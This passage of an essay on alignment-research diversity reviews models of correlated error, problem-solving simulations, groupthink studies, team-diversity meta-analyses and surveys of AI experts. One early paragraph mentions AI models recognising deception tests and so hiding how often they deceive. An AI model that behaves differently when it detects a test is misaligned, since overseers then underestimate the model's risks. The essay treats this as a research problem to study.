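If the errors of a group's members correlate at r, the group is never worth more than 1/r independent judges, however large it grows. That limit is 20 judges at a correlation of 0.05 and 5 at 0.2. Twenty people whose errors correlate at 0.05 are worth about ten independent judges, twice as many as a thousand people at 0.2. For a growing field, this is probably the best mathematical argument for diversity, because beyond a certain size more people of the same kind add almost nothing. But it only supports recruiting people whose errors correlate less with everyone else's and who are about as accurate.

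A bias that everyone shares is worse still. Suppose each person's guess is too low by 3 on average, with independent individual errors that have a variance of 36. One person's expected squared error is 9 + 36, or 45. For the average of four people's guesses it is 9 + 9, or 18, and for the average of a hundred it is 9.36. The individual errors average out, but the 9 from the shared bias remains however many people guess. If every researcher tests for deception with questions that models can recognise as tests, they will all underestimate how often models deceive, and adding researchers who use the same tests will only make the field more confident in an estimate that is too low.

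Majority voting has the same weakness. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a shared misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority's chance falls to about 2%.

These models fit forecasts, such as the chance that a new AI model could help someone build a weapon. They are less suited to finding a proof or a bug, where one correct answer is worth more than the average of many wrong ones. Alignment research includes many tasks of both kinds. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier research found diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for hard technical or mathematical problems.

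### Varied problem-solvers against the best ones

In the most famous model of diversity, people search for a solution and improve on each other's attempts. The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page presented it in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They placed 2,000 possible solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated problem-solver, or agent, had an ordered list of three different step sizes from 1 to 12, which allows 1,320 possible agents.

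An agent with the list 1, 4, 11 that starts at solution 500 first checks solution 501 and moves there if it is better. It then checks 4 places ahead, then 11, then 1 again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a better solution. In a team, each agent starts where the previous one stopped, and the team finishes when no agent can find an improvement.

Hong and Page ranked the agents by the average value each reached alone from all the starting points. They then compared a team of the ten best agents with a team of ten picked at random. Over 50 trials, the best agents averaged 92.56 and the random agents 94.53. When the steps could be as long as 20, the gap widened, with averages of 93.52 for the best agents and 96.08 for the random agents. In teams of 20, the gap narrowed, with averages of 93.78 and 94.72, because the top 20 agents were more varied than the top ten.

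The best agents did worse as a team because they were so alike. In one run of a later replication, all nine top agents had the steps 4 and 12 on their lists. A team gets stuck only where every member is stuck, and agents with similar steps get stuck in similar places.

The agents also differed very little in ability. In a run that Hong and Page present as typical, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing agents at random lowered the team's average ability only slightly. An AI lab that picked engineers at random from its applicants would lose far more ability. However, Hong and Page assume that all the candidates are capable, which fits a shortlist better than it fits everyone who applies.

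To explain the simulation, they proved a theorem with four main assumptions. No agent ever makes a solution worse. No agent can find the best solution from every starting point. Wherever one agent gets stuck short of the best solution, some other agent can find an improvement. One agent is better on average than each of the others. Under these assumptions, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group is certain to beat an equally large group of top performers. Page later described this as "a mathematical truth" and advised employers to keep it in mind when hiring.

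### The dispute over the theorem

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem has almost no content. It allows unlimited copies of each agent, and Thompson uses a die to show why that matters. Suppose there are six agents, one for each face, and Agent 1 is the best. A random group of fifty agents, chosen by fifty throws, will almost certainly include all six. Ten thousand throws will produce far more than fifty copies of Agent 1, so the "best" fifty will all be Agent 1. Since copies get stuck in the same place, fifty of them do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares all six agents with Agent 1 alone, and it assumes from the start that the six can always solve the problem together but Agent 1 sometimes fails alone.

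Thompson also showed that the theorem was false as published. If two solutions can have the same value, agents may move back and forth between two mediocre solutions without ever reaching the best one. Separately, Thompson objected that the simulation's results might come from randomness. When Thompson built teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, they did worse than a typical random team.

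Romaniega agrees that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Hong and Page introduced it with the example of a company that has tested 1,000 applicants and must choose between 20 of the top scorers and 20 people picked at random. Romaniega points out that the theorem instead compares the top scorer alone with a group large enough to include everyone needed to beat that person, and this group generally includes the top scorer too.

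Romaniega then changed some assumptions to get the opposite result. Agents can now disagree, and a disagreement ends the search. Members of the able group think much alike but never make a solution worse. The diverse group is as varied as possible, except that one member makes a mistake at one point. The able group always finds the best solution, while the diverse group sometimes doesn't. This is good evidence that the choice of assumptions largely determines which group does better, though Romaniega doesn't present it as a discovery about real groups.

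The assumption about copies is wrong for people, since two equally good engineers would divide the work, but it is closer to the truth for AI agents. If a lab runs fifty copies of one model on a problem, they may often get stuck in the same places, though random variation in their answers will help somewhat.

Daniel Kuehn defended the theorem in 2017, arguing that a rule for breaking ties fixes Thompson's counterexample and that the other criticisms do little to undermine how political theorists use the result. Romaniega replies that a tie-breaking rule would only select one of the two mediocre solutions, without bringing anyone closer to the best one. Romaniega seems right. The stronger assumption that somebody can always make a strict improvement does repair the theorem, but it makes the conclusion even more obvious.

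The simulation has held up better. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated it with teams of nine, and the random team won 97.6% of 1,000 runs. They also answered Thompson's point about randomness. Hong and Page's diversity measure treats the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, although both contain the same three steps. When Grim and colleagues built teams to cover as many different steps as possible, those teams beat the random ones. Singer made a similar case in a separate paper.

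### When the best agents win

Grim and colleagues still thought people had concluded far too much from the result. In the original simulation, a solution's value is unrelated to its neighbours' values, so an agent that excels on one circle does so mostly by luck and has no advantage on the next. Real experts in fuel efficiency, by contrast, can judge next year's cars as well as this year's.

To model expertise, Grim and colleagues set random values only at some points and drew straight lines between them, so that good solutions tended to have good neighbours. When those points were more than about four places apart, the best agents won, but only narrowly. Agents that did well on one such circle now tended to do well on others.

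The random teams won again when the available steps were long enough, roughly three times the distance between the random points. They also did better when all the agents searched at once and then moved to the best solution found, instead of taking turns. In larger teams, random selection worked better than choosing the best agents, but in smaller teams it worked worse. Teams that combined the two kinds of agent often did better than teams of either kind alone.

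Grim and colleagues concluded that diversity can beat ability but often doesn't, and that the model provides no evidence about whether recruiting more women would lead to more scientific discoveries. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports another replication and concludes that Hong and Page's models can't provide reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

These criticisms don't undermine a more modest lesson, that a person's value to a team depends on who else is on it. Once a team has hired its top-ranked applicant, the one ranked tenth may add more than the one ranked second, if the tenth uses an unusual method and the second works exactly like the first. This complicates Alexandr Wang's case for hiring on merit, because the best person for a team may not have the best individual score.

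The models concern cognitive diversity. Hong and Page warn that demographically mixed groups often have more conflict and less trust, which their model leaves out. The models also assume that every agent agrees about which solutions are better. Engineers can usually agree on whether a method finds a flaw that a colleague planted in an AI model, but a Confucian and a utilitarian discussing what an assistant owes a user's mother disagree about what would count as an improvement. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, even if its other assumptions hold.

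### Keeping alternatives alive

Researchers also choose which ideas to test, and their choices determine what evidence they see. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this in papers from 2007 and 2010. Suppose an established way of training models to be honest works half the time. A new way works 55% of the time, but nobody knows that yet. Each researcher tests whichever method looks better to her, shares the results with her contacts and updates her estimates.

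Each researcher estimates the new method's success rate from a tally of successes and failures. She might start out as if she had seen it succeed three times and fail twice, which gives a rate of 60%. If it then succeeds in only four of ten tests, her estimate falls to 7/15, about 47%, and she returns to the old method. If her colleagues had similar expectations and saw the same ten tests, they will return to it too. Nobody then tests the new method, so no new evidence can correct the mistake.

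Zollman compared groups whose members all shared results with each other and groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher heard from only two neighbours. The rings took longer to agree, but they settled on the better method more often. Unlucky results spread slowly in a ring, so some researchers kept testing the alternative. Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers lost interest in the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

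Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that less communication helped only when learning was hard because there were few researchers, the two methods were almost equally good, and each round of tests produced little data. Otherwise, groups that shared all their results were about as reliable as groups that shared less, and they reached agreement sooner.

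*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many other models support the broader idea that groups benefit from pursuing several approaches for a while. A field can do this without recruiting different people. In a doctoral dissertation, Jingyi Wu (2023) found that a group can do better in the end if members switch to a randomly chosen solution that beats their own instead of copying the best one available. A funder could achieve something similar by paying two teams from the same university to test rival methods.

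Who works with whom also matters. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) found that agents with different abilities did best when mixed. But when agents differed in what they knew, they did best in the long run if they were clustered with others who had similar knowledge, because this preserved the differences between clusters. On this model, the separation between the AI safety and AI ethics communities could have some value for the field as a whole.

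That value depends on each community eventually learning from the other. *Challenging the consensus* models a minority that has found a better solution and tries to spread it to people who have already made up their minds. The minority struggled much more if it was small or if people tended to conform, but the level of trust made little difference.

### Trust and conformity in mixed groups

The philosophers Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel asked whether demographic diversity could help a group even if it brought no new knowledge or methods. They divided the agents in Zollman's model into two social groups whose evidence was equally good. Agents fully trusted results from their own group but gave results from the other group a weight between 0 and 1.

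When everyone shared results with everyone else, some distrust made the group more likely to agree on the better method. Near-total distrust produced the worst outcomes, and complete trust produced the second worst. Moderate distrust slowed the spread of misleading results, much as a ring network does, and it helped most when the two groups were similar in size. In ring networks, where results already spread slowly, moderate distrust made little difference and strong distrust did a lot of harm.

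Fazelpour and Steel warn that managers shouldn't take this as a reason to create distrust between employees. The distrust in the model is a prejudice, since neither group's evidence is worse than the other's. A lab could get the same benefit more fairly by making everyone slower to accept a first result, whoever produced it.

In a second simulation, each agent weighed its own estimate of a method against the method's popularity among its own social group. In a team of ten men, all ten could choose the same method, which put the greatest possible pressure to conform on any man who doubted it. In a team of five men and five women, the pressure on a man could be at most half as strong, so he was freer to test the method he believed in.

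Mixed groups did better than uniform ones when the wish to conform was weak. When it was stronger, the two social groups often settled on different methods and stayed divided, and uniform groups did better. A stronger wish to conform made every kind of group less successful.

The simulation is less convincing about minorities. A woman in the model feels no pressure from the men around her. But women are a small minority of new technical staff, and a woman may worry a lot about what her male colleagues think, especially if one of them decides on her promotion. Fazelpour and Steel acknowledge that they left out differences in status. They took their assumptions about trust and conformity from experiments, so the simulations explore what follows if people behave that way but aren't further evidence that they do.

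### When one group ignores another's evidence

*Epistemic advantage on the margin* (Wu, 2022) models one-way distrust, in which a dominant group ignores or discounts evidence from a marginalised group, while the marginalised group learns from everyone. As before, the agents choose between two methods, and both groups are equally competent.

When the dominant group ignored the marginalised group completely, the marginalised agents reached the truth more often and faster than the dominant ones. They also reached it more often than agents in a community where everyone listened to each other. Wu explains that the dominant group explores the options for longer because it ignores some of the evidence, and that the marginalised agents can learn from this longer exploration as well as from their own tests. But the community as a whole reached the truth less often and more slowly than one in which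 everyone listened.

Wu offers this as one possible explanation of the standpoint theorists' claim that marginalised people sometimes know better. On this explanation, their advantage comes entirely from having more evidence, not from any special insight gained through hardship. This requires that the marginalised group can see what the dominant group has found. The annotators who rate chatbot answers usually can't, because the lab doesn't share its results with them. Chinese alignment researchers are a closer match, because many of them read papers in English while few of their American colleagues read papers in Chinese.

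A group can gain the same advantage by keeping its own evidence secret. In Wu's simulations, scientists learned better than the rest of the community when they read everyone else's results but withheld their own. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, because each group learns best if it alone withholds, worst if it shares while the others withhold, and moderately well if everyone shares. AI companies face this dilemma when they read public safety research and decide how much of their own to publish.

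### Testing the models on alignment research

Wu and Zollman, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, discuss how hard it is to tell when a network model applies to a real community. Some of the data needed to judge this for alignment research would be fairly easy to collect.

Analysts could first test the formula for correlated error by asking several hundred researchers to forecast results that will be known within a year, such as whether a new training method will survive an outside test. The researchers would also report their gender, country, training and moral views. Analysts could then compare how closely errors correlate within and between groups, as Bo Cowgill and colleagues did in an experiment with AI engineers. If men's errors correlated as closely with women's as with other men's, hiring more women would do little to reduce correlated error. If the errors of people who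 read the same forum correlated especially closely, the field should recruit outside that forum. The test depends on known results, because comparing forecasts only with each other would miss a bias that everyone shares, so it can't be used to check forecasts of extinction.

Hong and Page's model best fits technical problems on which a team can recognise progress. A lab could test it by hiding flaws in several AI models and comparing how well teams of the top individual scorers and teams chosen for their different methods find them. Repeating the test with new flaws would show whether the same individuals keep doing well. If they do, the work resembles the smoother problems on which Grim and colleagues' best agents won, at least when the range of methods was narrow. If people who find one flaw are hardly more likely to find the next, varied methods become more valuable.

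Zollman's model fits alignment in one respect, because the field is small and many researchers read the same forum, so results can spread quickly. Whether learning is hard enough to make premature consensus a danger depends on the question. Researchers can run thousands of tests on an existing model, so unlucky early results are less likely to mislead them. But they have almost no data on whether a method will still work on much more capable systems, so a premature consensus on that question could last a long time. Historians of the field could look for approaches that most researchers dropped after one discouraging result, and count how often someone tried them again and succeeded.

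To test the models of trust and conformity, analysts could check whose results researchers cite and repeat. They could also ask researchers to rate a disputed claim anonymously, and then again some weeks later in front of their team. If Fazelpour and Steel are right, people in mixed teams should move less towards their colleagues' view than people in uniform teams. Answers from women on mostly male teams would be especially useful, because the model leaves out the pressure they may feel from the men.

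## Experiments on groupthink and team diversity

The mathematical models leave out features of real teams, such as a chairman who has already made up his mind or a junior member who wants a promotion. Psychologists have studied groupthink in historical decisions and in the laboratory since the 1970s, and hundreds of studies have compared the performance of more and less diverse teams.

### Janis's theory

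Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, proposed the theory of groupthink in 1971 to explain why able advisers sometimes agree on disastrous plans. According to Esser's research review, *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998), Janis built the theory by comparing four American fiascos with two successes. The fiascos were the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. The successes were the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

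President Kennedy and many of the same advisers handled both the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Cuban missile crisis, so a change of advisers is unlikely to explain why the second went so much better. Before the invasion, the historian Arthur Schlesinger had doubts but played them down. During the missile crisis, Kennedy invited outside experts, split his advisers into smaller groups and stayed away from some meetings to avoid swaying them.

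*Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) sets out the full theory. Groupthink requires a cohesive group, one whose members value belonging to it, but cohesion isn't enough. The risk is greater if the group is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a preferred answer, lacks a methodical procedure, or consists of people with similar backgrounds and ideologies. Stress adds to the risk, especially when members see little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's or have recently failed.

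Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects, and some appoint themselves "mindguards" who keep bad news from the group. The group then considers few options, ignores the risks of its choice and makes no backup plan.

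Janis added similarity among members to his theory of groupthink only in 1982, after studying how President Nixon and his aides covered up the Watergate burglary.

### Tests of the theory

Other researchers have re-examined Janis's cases. Esser reports that McCauley, in 1989, found that the best predictors of groupthink were isolation, similarity among members and a leader who promotes a favoured plan. Tetlock and colleagues examined ten decisions in 1992 and found that faults in a group's structure and procedures encouraged members to seek agreement. They found no evidence that cohesion or stress had this effect, although Janis had considered cohesion essential.

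Two further cases suggest that similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for groupthink. Esser's study of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which NASA launched a space shuttle despite warnings about the cold, found all of Janis's conditions except similarity. Neck and Moorhead found similarity, cohesion, isolation and stress in the jury at the trial of the carmaker John DeLorean, but no symptoms of groupthink. They attributed this mainly to the jury's methodical decision-making. All these case studies depend on researchers' judgements about how a group behaved, and the researchers often already knew how the decision had turned out.

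Laboratory experiments avoid that problem, but they have given Janis's theory less support. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions by having people play roles in a group decision. Aldag reports that the results supported two of the predictions and significantly contradicted seven. Park concluded that Janis was "only partially correct", which seems to overstate the support he found. Janis's idea about leaders has more support. In *Testing the groupthink model*, groups whose leaders promoted their own solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster than other groups.

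Researchers have adequately tested only a few of the 24 variables in groupthink theory, according to *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011). People have applied the theory nonetheless. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* lists its use to explain Ford's decision to sell the Edsel, a famously unsuccessful car, and a German company's decision to sell thalidomide.

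Many people use "groupthink" simply to mean that a group was too eager to agree. That idea is older than Janis's theory and has much better evidence. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a volunteer judged the length of lines after several actors had given the same obviously wrong answer. Volunteers repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, but much less often when one actor gave the right answer.

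The ally in Asch's conformity experiments only had to disagree aloud, and didn't need to be of a different race or sex. A varied staff might include more people willing to disagree, but a manager might also draw out dissent by asking for objections before giving an opinion. The demographic makeup of an AI company's staff is therefore poor evidence of groupthink, much weaker than finding that several employees doubted a decision and kept quiet.

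McCauley also distinguished members who went along with a plan in public despite private doubts from members who had come to believe in it. Of the six decisions he classed as groupthink, he found members hiding doubts in two, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, and only sincere belief in the other four. An anonymous survey could reveal private doubts, but it wouldn't help a group whose members all believed in a bad plan, because that group needs someone who thinks differently.

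### How diverse teams perform

*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is the largest summary of research on team diversity. This meta-analysis combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, found through searches in 13 languages. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis because they liked its result. They also decided beforehand that a correlation below 0.1 would be too small to matter.

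Every average fell below that line. The table compares their results with three of the 11 earlier meta-analyses they list, by Hülsheger and colleagues (2009), Joshi and Roh (2009) and van Dijk and colleagues (2012). Job-related diversity means differences in things like role and length of service. The categories don't match exactly because Joshi and Roh counted education as job-related.

| Meta-analysis | Demographic | Job-related | Cognitive |
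|---|---|---|---|
| Hülsheger and colleagues | −0.13 | 0.15 | |
| Joshi and Roh | −0.03 | 0.04 | |
| Van Dijk and colleagues | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Wallrich and colleagues | 0.014 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

Hülsheger and colleagues' larger figures come from only 23 results, and the other figures are tiny. If diversity and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.014 means that the more demographically diverse of two randomly chosen teams will perform better about 50.4% of the time. For job-related diversity, the more diverse team will perform better about 51.3% of the time.

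Results vary a lot around these averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that in 80% of settings the correlation for demographic diversity lies between −0.18 and 0.21. The more diverse of two teams would perform better about 57% of the time at the top of that range and about 44% at the bottom. So diversity may matter quite a lot in some settings, but the researchers had limited success in identifying which. For example, they couldn't test whether it makes a difference if members feel safe to speak up, because too few studies had measured this.

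The correlation depended somewhat on the kind of work. For all kinds of diversity together, it was 0.058 among research and development teams and 0.020 among other teams. It was also higher for complex tasks and where the outcome was creativity or innovation, but those increases came from job-related and cognitive diversity, not demographic diversity. This mildly supports hiring people with varied training to do alignment research, though even 0.058 is a very weak correlation.

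The data are hard to apply to an AI lab for several reasons. About 43% of the results concern top management teams. Most of the demographic results concern gender or age, and only 9% concern race or ethnicity. The "cognitive" category mostly covers differences in level of education and degree subject, which are poor measures of how people approach a problem and even poorer measures of their moral outlook. The few studies of differing values found no clear average effect. Most of the evidence is also correlational, so a company that became diverse because its success let it afford to recruit widely would look like one that succeeded because it was diverse.

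Publication bias may also have made demographic diversity look more beneficial than it is. Significant negative results appeared in published work only about a third as often as Wallrich and colleagues' model predicted.

The average effects may be small because diversity has good and bad effects that largely cancel out, as Persuasion's *Diversity Won't Make Your Company More (Or Less) Productive* suggests after an interview with Wallrich. Members of a diverse team may share more information, but they may also divide into "us" and "them". Traylor, Dinh and colleagues looked for both effects across 38,304 teams in *It's about the process, not the product* (2024). They found that demographically diverse teams divided more, but did not find the expected improvement in how teams used information.

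How a team forms may also matter. *Augmenting Team Diversity and Performance by Enabling Agency and Fairness Criteria* (2024) describes a laboratory experiment with 332 people, in which those placed in highly diverse teams by an algorithm struggled to work with unfamiliar colleagues. Joshi and Roh found that gender and ethnic diversity had worse effects in industries where most workers were alike. AI is such an industry, at least for gender. A lab that hires two women into a team of twenty men and changes nothing else shouldn't expect its research to improve. But Joshi and Roh's finding may reflect how majorities treat newcomers, in which case the problem could shrink as more women join.

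### Juries and scientific teams

A well-known experiment by the psychologist Samuel Sommers, published in 2006, found benefits from racial diversity in juries. Mock jurors watched a video summary of the trial of a black man accused of sexual assault. Some of the six-person juries were all white, while others had four white and two black members. The mixed juries deliberated for about 51 minutes on average, compared with 38 for the all-white juries. They also discussed more facts (about 30, compared with 26) and made fewer factual errors (about four, compared with seven).

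The black jurors' contributions don't fully explain these differences. White jurors in mixed groups cited more facts and made fewer errors than white jurors in all-white groups, and they were less inclined to convict even before the discussion started. Perhaps they prepared more carefully because they expected someone to challenge them. This is evidence from real people for the possibility that Fazelpour and Steel simulated, in which a mixed group reasons better even if its newcomers bring no special knowledge.

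However, Sommers used only about 30 juries and one trial, in which race was an obvious issue. Nobody could score the verdicts as right or wrong, so although the racially mixed juries were more careful, we don't know whether they were more often correct. White engineers might also become more careful when a mixed team discusses a policing algorithm, but there is less reason to expect this when the team is looking for a bug in training code.

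In an observational study of 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that mixed-gender teams were more likely than same-gender teams of equal size to combine earlier work in unusual ways and to produce papers that were among the most cited. The advantage grew as teams neared gender balance. It remained when Yang and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher, so better scientists joining mixed teams can't fully explain it.

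But these scientists were not randomly assigned to their teams. A well-funded project may attract a wider range of collaborators and more attention, and a leader who is good at running teams may also be good at recruiting women. Citations also measure influence, and a mistaken paper can be influential. The study gives good reason to think that including both men and women doesn't handicap a scientific team, but it is weaker evidence that adding women to a particular team would improve its ideas.

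### Programmers and their data

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment closest to the dispute about AI labs in *Biased Programmers?*. They tested whether biased predictions come mainly from the people who write an algorithm or from the data they train it on. Meredith Whittaker, a co-author of *Discriminating Systems*, had blamed the people, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website.

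Cowgill and colleagues asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write a program that predicted people's maths ability from the kind of personal details found on a job application. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 people who weren't in the training data. The details and scores came from the OECD's international survey of adult skills. Because everyone in the survey had taken a maths test, the researchers could check all 8.2 million predictions against real scores. They also had the programs assess pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

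About four in five of the engineers were taking a university bootcamp in machine learning, where the task counted towards their grade. The rest were freelancers with nearly four years' experience on average. Of the whole group, 71% were men, 52% were East Asian, 28% were white, 15% were Indian and about 5% were black or Latino.

The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

- One group received a representative sample of training data.
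- Another received a biased sample, with no warning.
- A third received the biased sample and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The last received the biased sample, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for unrepresentative data.

In their 2019 registration of the trial, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua explain that the biased sample was skewed against women, in line with stereotypes about who is good at maths. If, for example, most of the men in a company's records did well on a test and most of the women did badly, a program trained on those records will learn to predict low scores for women, even if men and women in the whole population score the same.

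The data was the main cause of biased predictions. Engineers with the representative sample wrote less biased programs. About a third of the benefit arose because better data made them work harder. They spent more hours on the task and responded more to the rewards for accuracy, presumably because their effort was more likely to succeed.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs than other engineers. They also found no evidence that engineers wrote less biased programs if they scored low on a test of unconscious associations between gender and careers. Female engineers were not detectably better at correcting data that were skewed against women.

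The simple reminder made programs more accurate, but mostly by reducing random error. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

Yet the engineers' identity did affect which mistakes they made. Two men were more likely to make similar prediction errors than a man and a woman were. The women's programs were as accurate as the men's, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's produced better results than averaging two men's. As a hypothetical example, if the correlation between errors were 0.2 for two men and zero for a man and a woman, averaging would reduce the mean squared error to 60% of one person's for the two men and 50% for the mixed pair.

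Averaging can't remove a shared bias, such as one that a man's program and a woman's have both picked up from the data, so the results don't show that mixed teams produce fairer algorithms. VentureBeat, a technology news site, misinterpreted the results and had to correct its headline and article.

This is the best evidence on whether the makeup of a technical team matters. It contradicts the claim that having more women or minority programmers is enough to make algorithms fairer, but it supports the claim that people from the same demographic group make correlated errors. The second claim is more relevant to alignment.

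The workshop paper doesn't state how strongly the errors correlated, and Cowgill's CV still listed the full study as a working paper in about 2023. Only about 20 of the engineers were black or Latino, roughly five in each group, so the finding about minorities is much weaker than the one about women. The researchers also couldn't assign gender at random, so men's errors may have been alike because more of them had taken the same courses or favoured the same software. If so, a lab could get the benefit by mixing people with different training.

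The engineers also worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards, so the experiment did not test whether a woman could persuade a man to change his program or whether he would ignore her. The engineers could not refuse the job, question whether employers should predict maths ability from personal details, or ask for better data. Standpoint theorists expect social position to matter most in choices like these. The engineers also did this work in 2019, and if a man and a woman now gave the task to the same AI model, the model's tendencies might make their errors much more alike.

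### An experiment with alignment researchers

AI safety has far too few people for an experiment that randomly assigns researchers to mixed or uniform alignment teams to see whether mixed teams make fewer shared mistakes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.058, the average for research and development teams, an experiment would need about 2,300 teams. The 1,100 people whom McAleese counted in AI safety would form only 275 teams of four, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.17 or more with the same reliability.

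Cowgill and colleagues' method would yield more data from fewer people. Experimenters could give 200 researchers the same set of AI models with a total of 40 hidden flaws, ask each person to work alone, and record which flaws each one found, producing 8,000 hits and misses. A computer could then sort the researchers into thousands of hypothetical teams and count the flaws that every member of a given team missed.

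If four researchers each miss half the flaws and their misses are unrelated, the team will overlook about 6% of the flaws, but if they all miss the same ones, it will overlook 50%. Experimenters could compare teams mixed by gender, nationality, training or moral outlook with uniform teams whose members scored equally well individually.

The researchers would then meet in randomly assigned teams and agree on a joint report. If a team left out a real flaw that one member had found alone, the experimenters could check the recording to see whether she had kept quiet or her colleagues had talked her out of it. If a team reported a real flaw that no member had found alone, discussion had helped. Comparing how often each happened in mixed and uniform teams would show whether teams still benefit from their members making different errors after they discuss their findings.

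If alignment researchers chose all the flaws, they would leave out any kind of failure that had never occurred to them, and the experiment would miss the blind spots it was meant to find. Some flaws should therefore come from outsiders, such as welfare caseworkers or Hindi speakers, or from failures that users discovered after a model's release. Moral questions would need a different measure, because there is often no agreed answer to score against. Before the experiment, people from several traditions could list their strongest objections to a proposed rule, and the experimenters could then count how many of those objections each team had considered.

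## How far identity predicts beliefs and values

People who argue about diversity often use gender or race as a stand-in for outlook, which is harder to measure. How well this works depends on how much the groups' average views differ and how much people within each group disagree.

### Optimism among AI experts

The best evidence on AI experts is a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, which McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) describe in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. It covered 1,013 people in the United States who had published or presented at one of 21 AI conferences. Among them, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 36% of women.

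That is a big gap, but people of the same gender still often disagree. If we pick two men at random, the chance that one is an optimist and the other isn't is 2 × 0.63 × 0.37, or about 47%. For a man and a woman, it is 0.63 × 0.64 + 0.37 × 0.36, or about 54%. Replacing one of the two men with a woman therefore raises the chance of disagreement by only seven percentage points.

The experts who weren't optimists either expected a negative effect, expected good and bad effects in equal measure, or weren't sure. If we count these and optimism as four separate answers, two women differ 69% of the time, slightly more often than a woman and a man (67%), while two men differ 55% of the time.

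Gender also helps only modestly in predicting what an individual expert thinks. Guessing that every expert was an optimist would be right about 57% of the time, while guessing that all the men and none of the women were optimists would be right about 63%. Because men far outnumbered women in the sample, they made up about two-thirds of the experts who weren't optimists.

Gender makes more difference to whether a group contains any doubters. The chance that all five members of a panel are optimists is about 10% if all are men and about 3% if two are women.

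The gap may not be entirely due to gender. The survey drew experts from conferences ranging from NeurIPS, which is mostly technical, to FAccT, which concerns fairness and accountability, and from groups such as Women in ML. If a larger share of the women than the men studied AI's harms, their subject could explain part of the gap. Employer mattered less than gender on this question, with 63% of experts at companies and 55% at universities being optimists. It mattered more on a question about companies themselves, where 60% of university experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies.

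Expertise predicted optimism better than gender did. Among American adults, 22% of men and 12% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Female experts were more likely to expect this than men in the general public, and three times as likely as women in the general public. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) reported almost the same figures for the public in February 2026, with 22% of men and 11% of women expecting a positive effect on society. A lab that hires a woman with a doctorate in machine learning shouldn't assume that she shares most women's view of AI.

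### Whose views AI designers consider

McClain and colleagues also asked the experts how well the people who design AI take different groups' experiences and views into account. The table gives the percentage who answered "very well" or "somewhat well".

| Group whose views designers consider | All experts | Male experts | Female experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 75 | 73 | 86 |
| White adults | 73 | 72 | 84 |
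| Asian adults | 50 | 52 | 47 |
| Women | 44 | 50 | 27 |
| Black adults | 27 | 30 | 17 |
| Hispanic adults | 25 | 29 | 15 |

These are only opinions about designers, but the men and women work in the same field and differ by 23 points on whether it considers women's views. They may notice different things or judge the same things by different standards.

Belonging to a group doesn't always make people more critical of how designers treat it. In the survey of the public, 23% of Hispanic adults thought designers consider Hispanic people's views well, compared with 15% of white adults.

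McClain and colleagues couldn't report the views of Black and Hispanic experts separately because too few took part. Black experts made up 2% of the sample (about 20 people) and Hispanic experts 5% (about 50), even though the researchers had included participants from groups such as Black in AI and Latinx in AI. A percentage based on 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The researchers attribute the shortage to the makeup of the field. They also conducted 30 longer interviews, including seven with Black experts and seven with Hispanic experts, but these can only illustrate opinions. The field's lack of racial diversity makes it hard to find out whether more racial diversity would change its views.

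### Alignment researchers on their own field

In the AE Studio survey, which covered matters closer to alignment research, Berg and colleagues found that female alignment researchers were slightly less likely than male ones to think of alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. The women were more likely to want the field to be multidisciplinary, and slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a background in a subject such as computer science, mathematics or physics.

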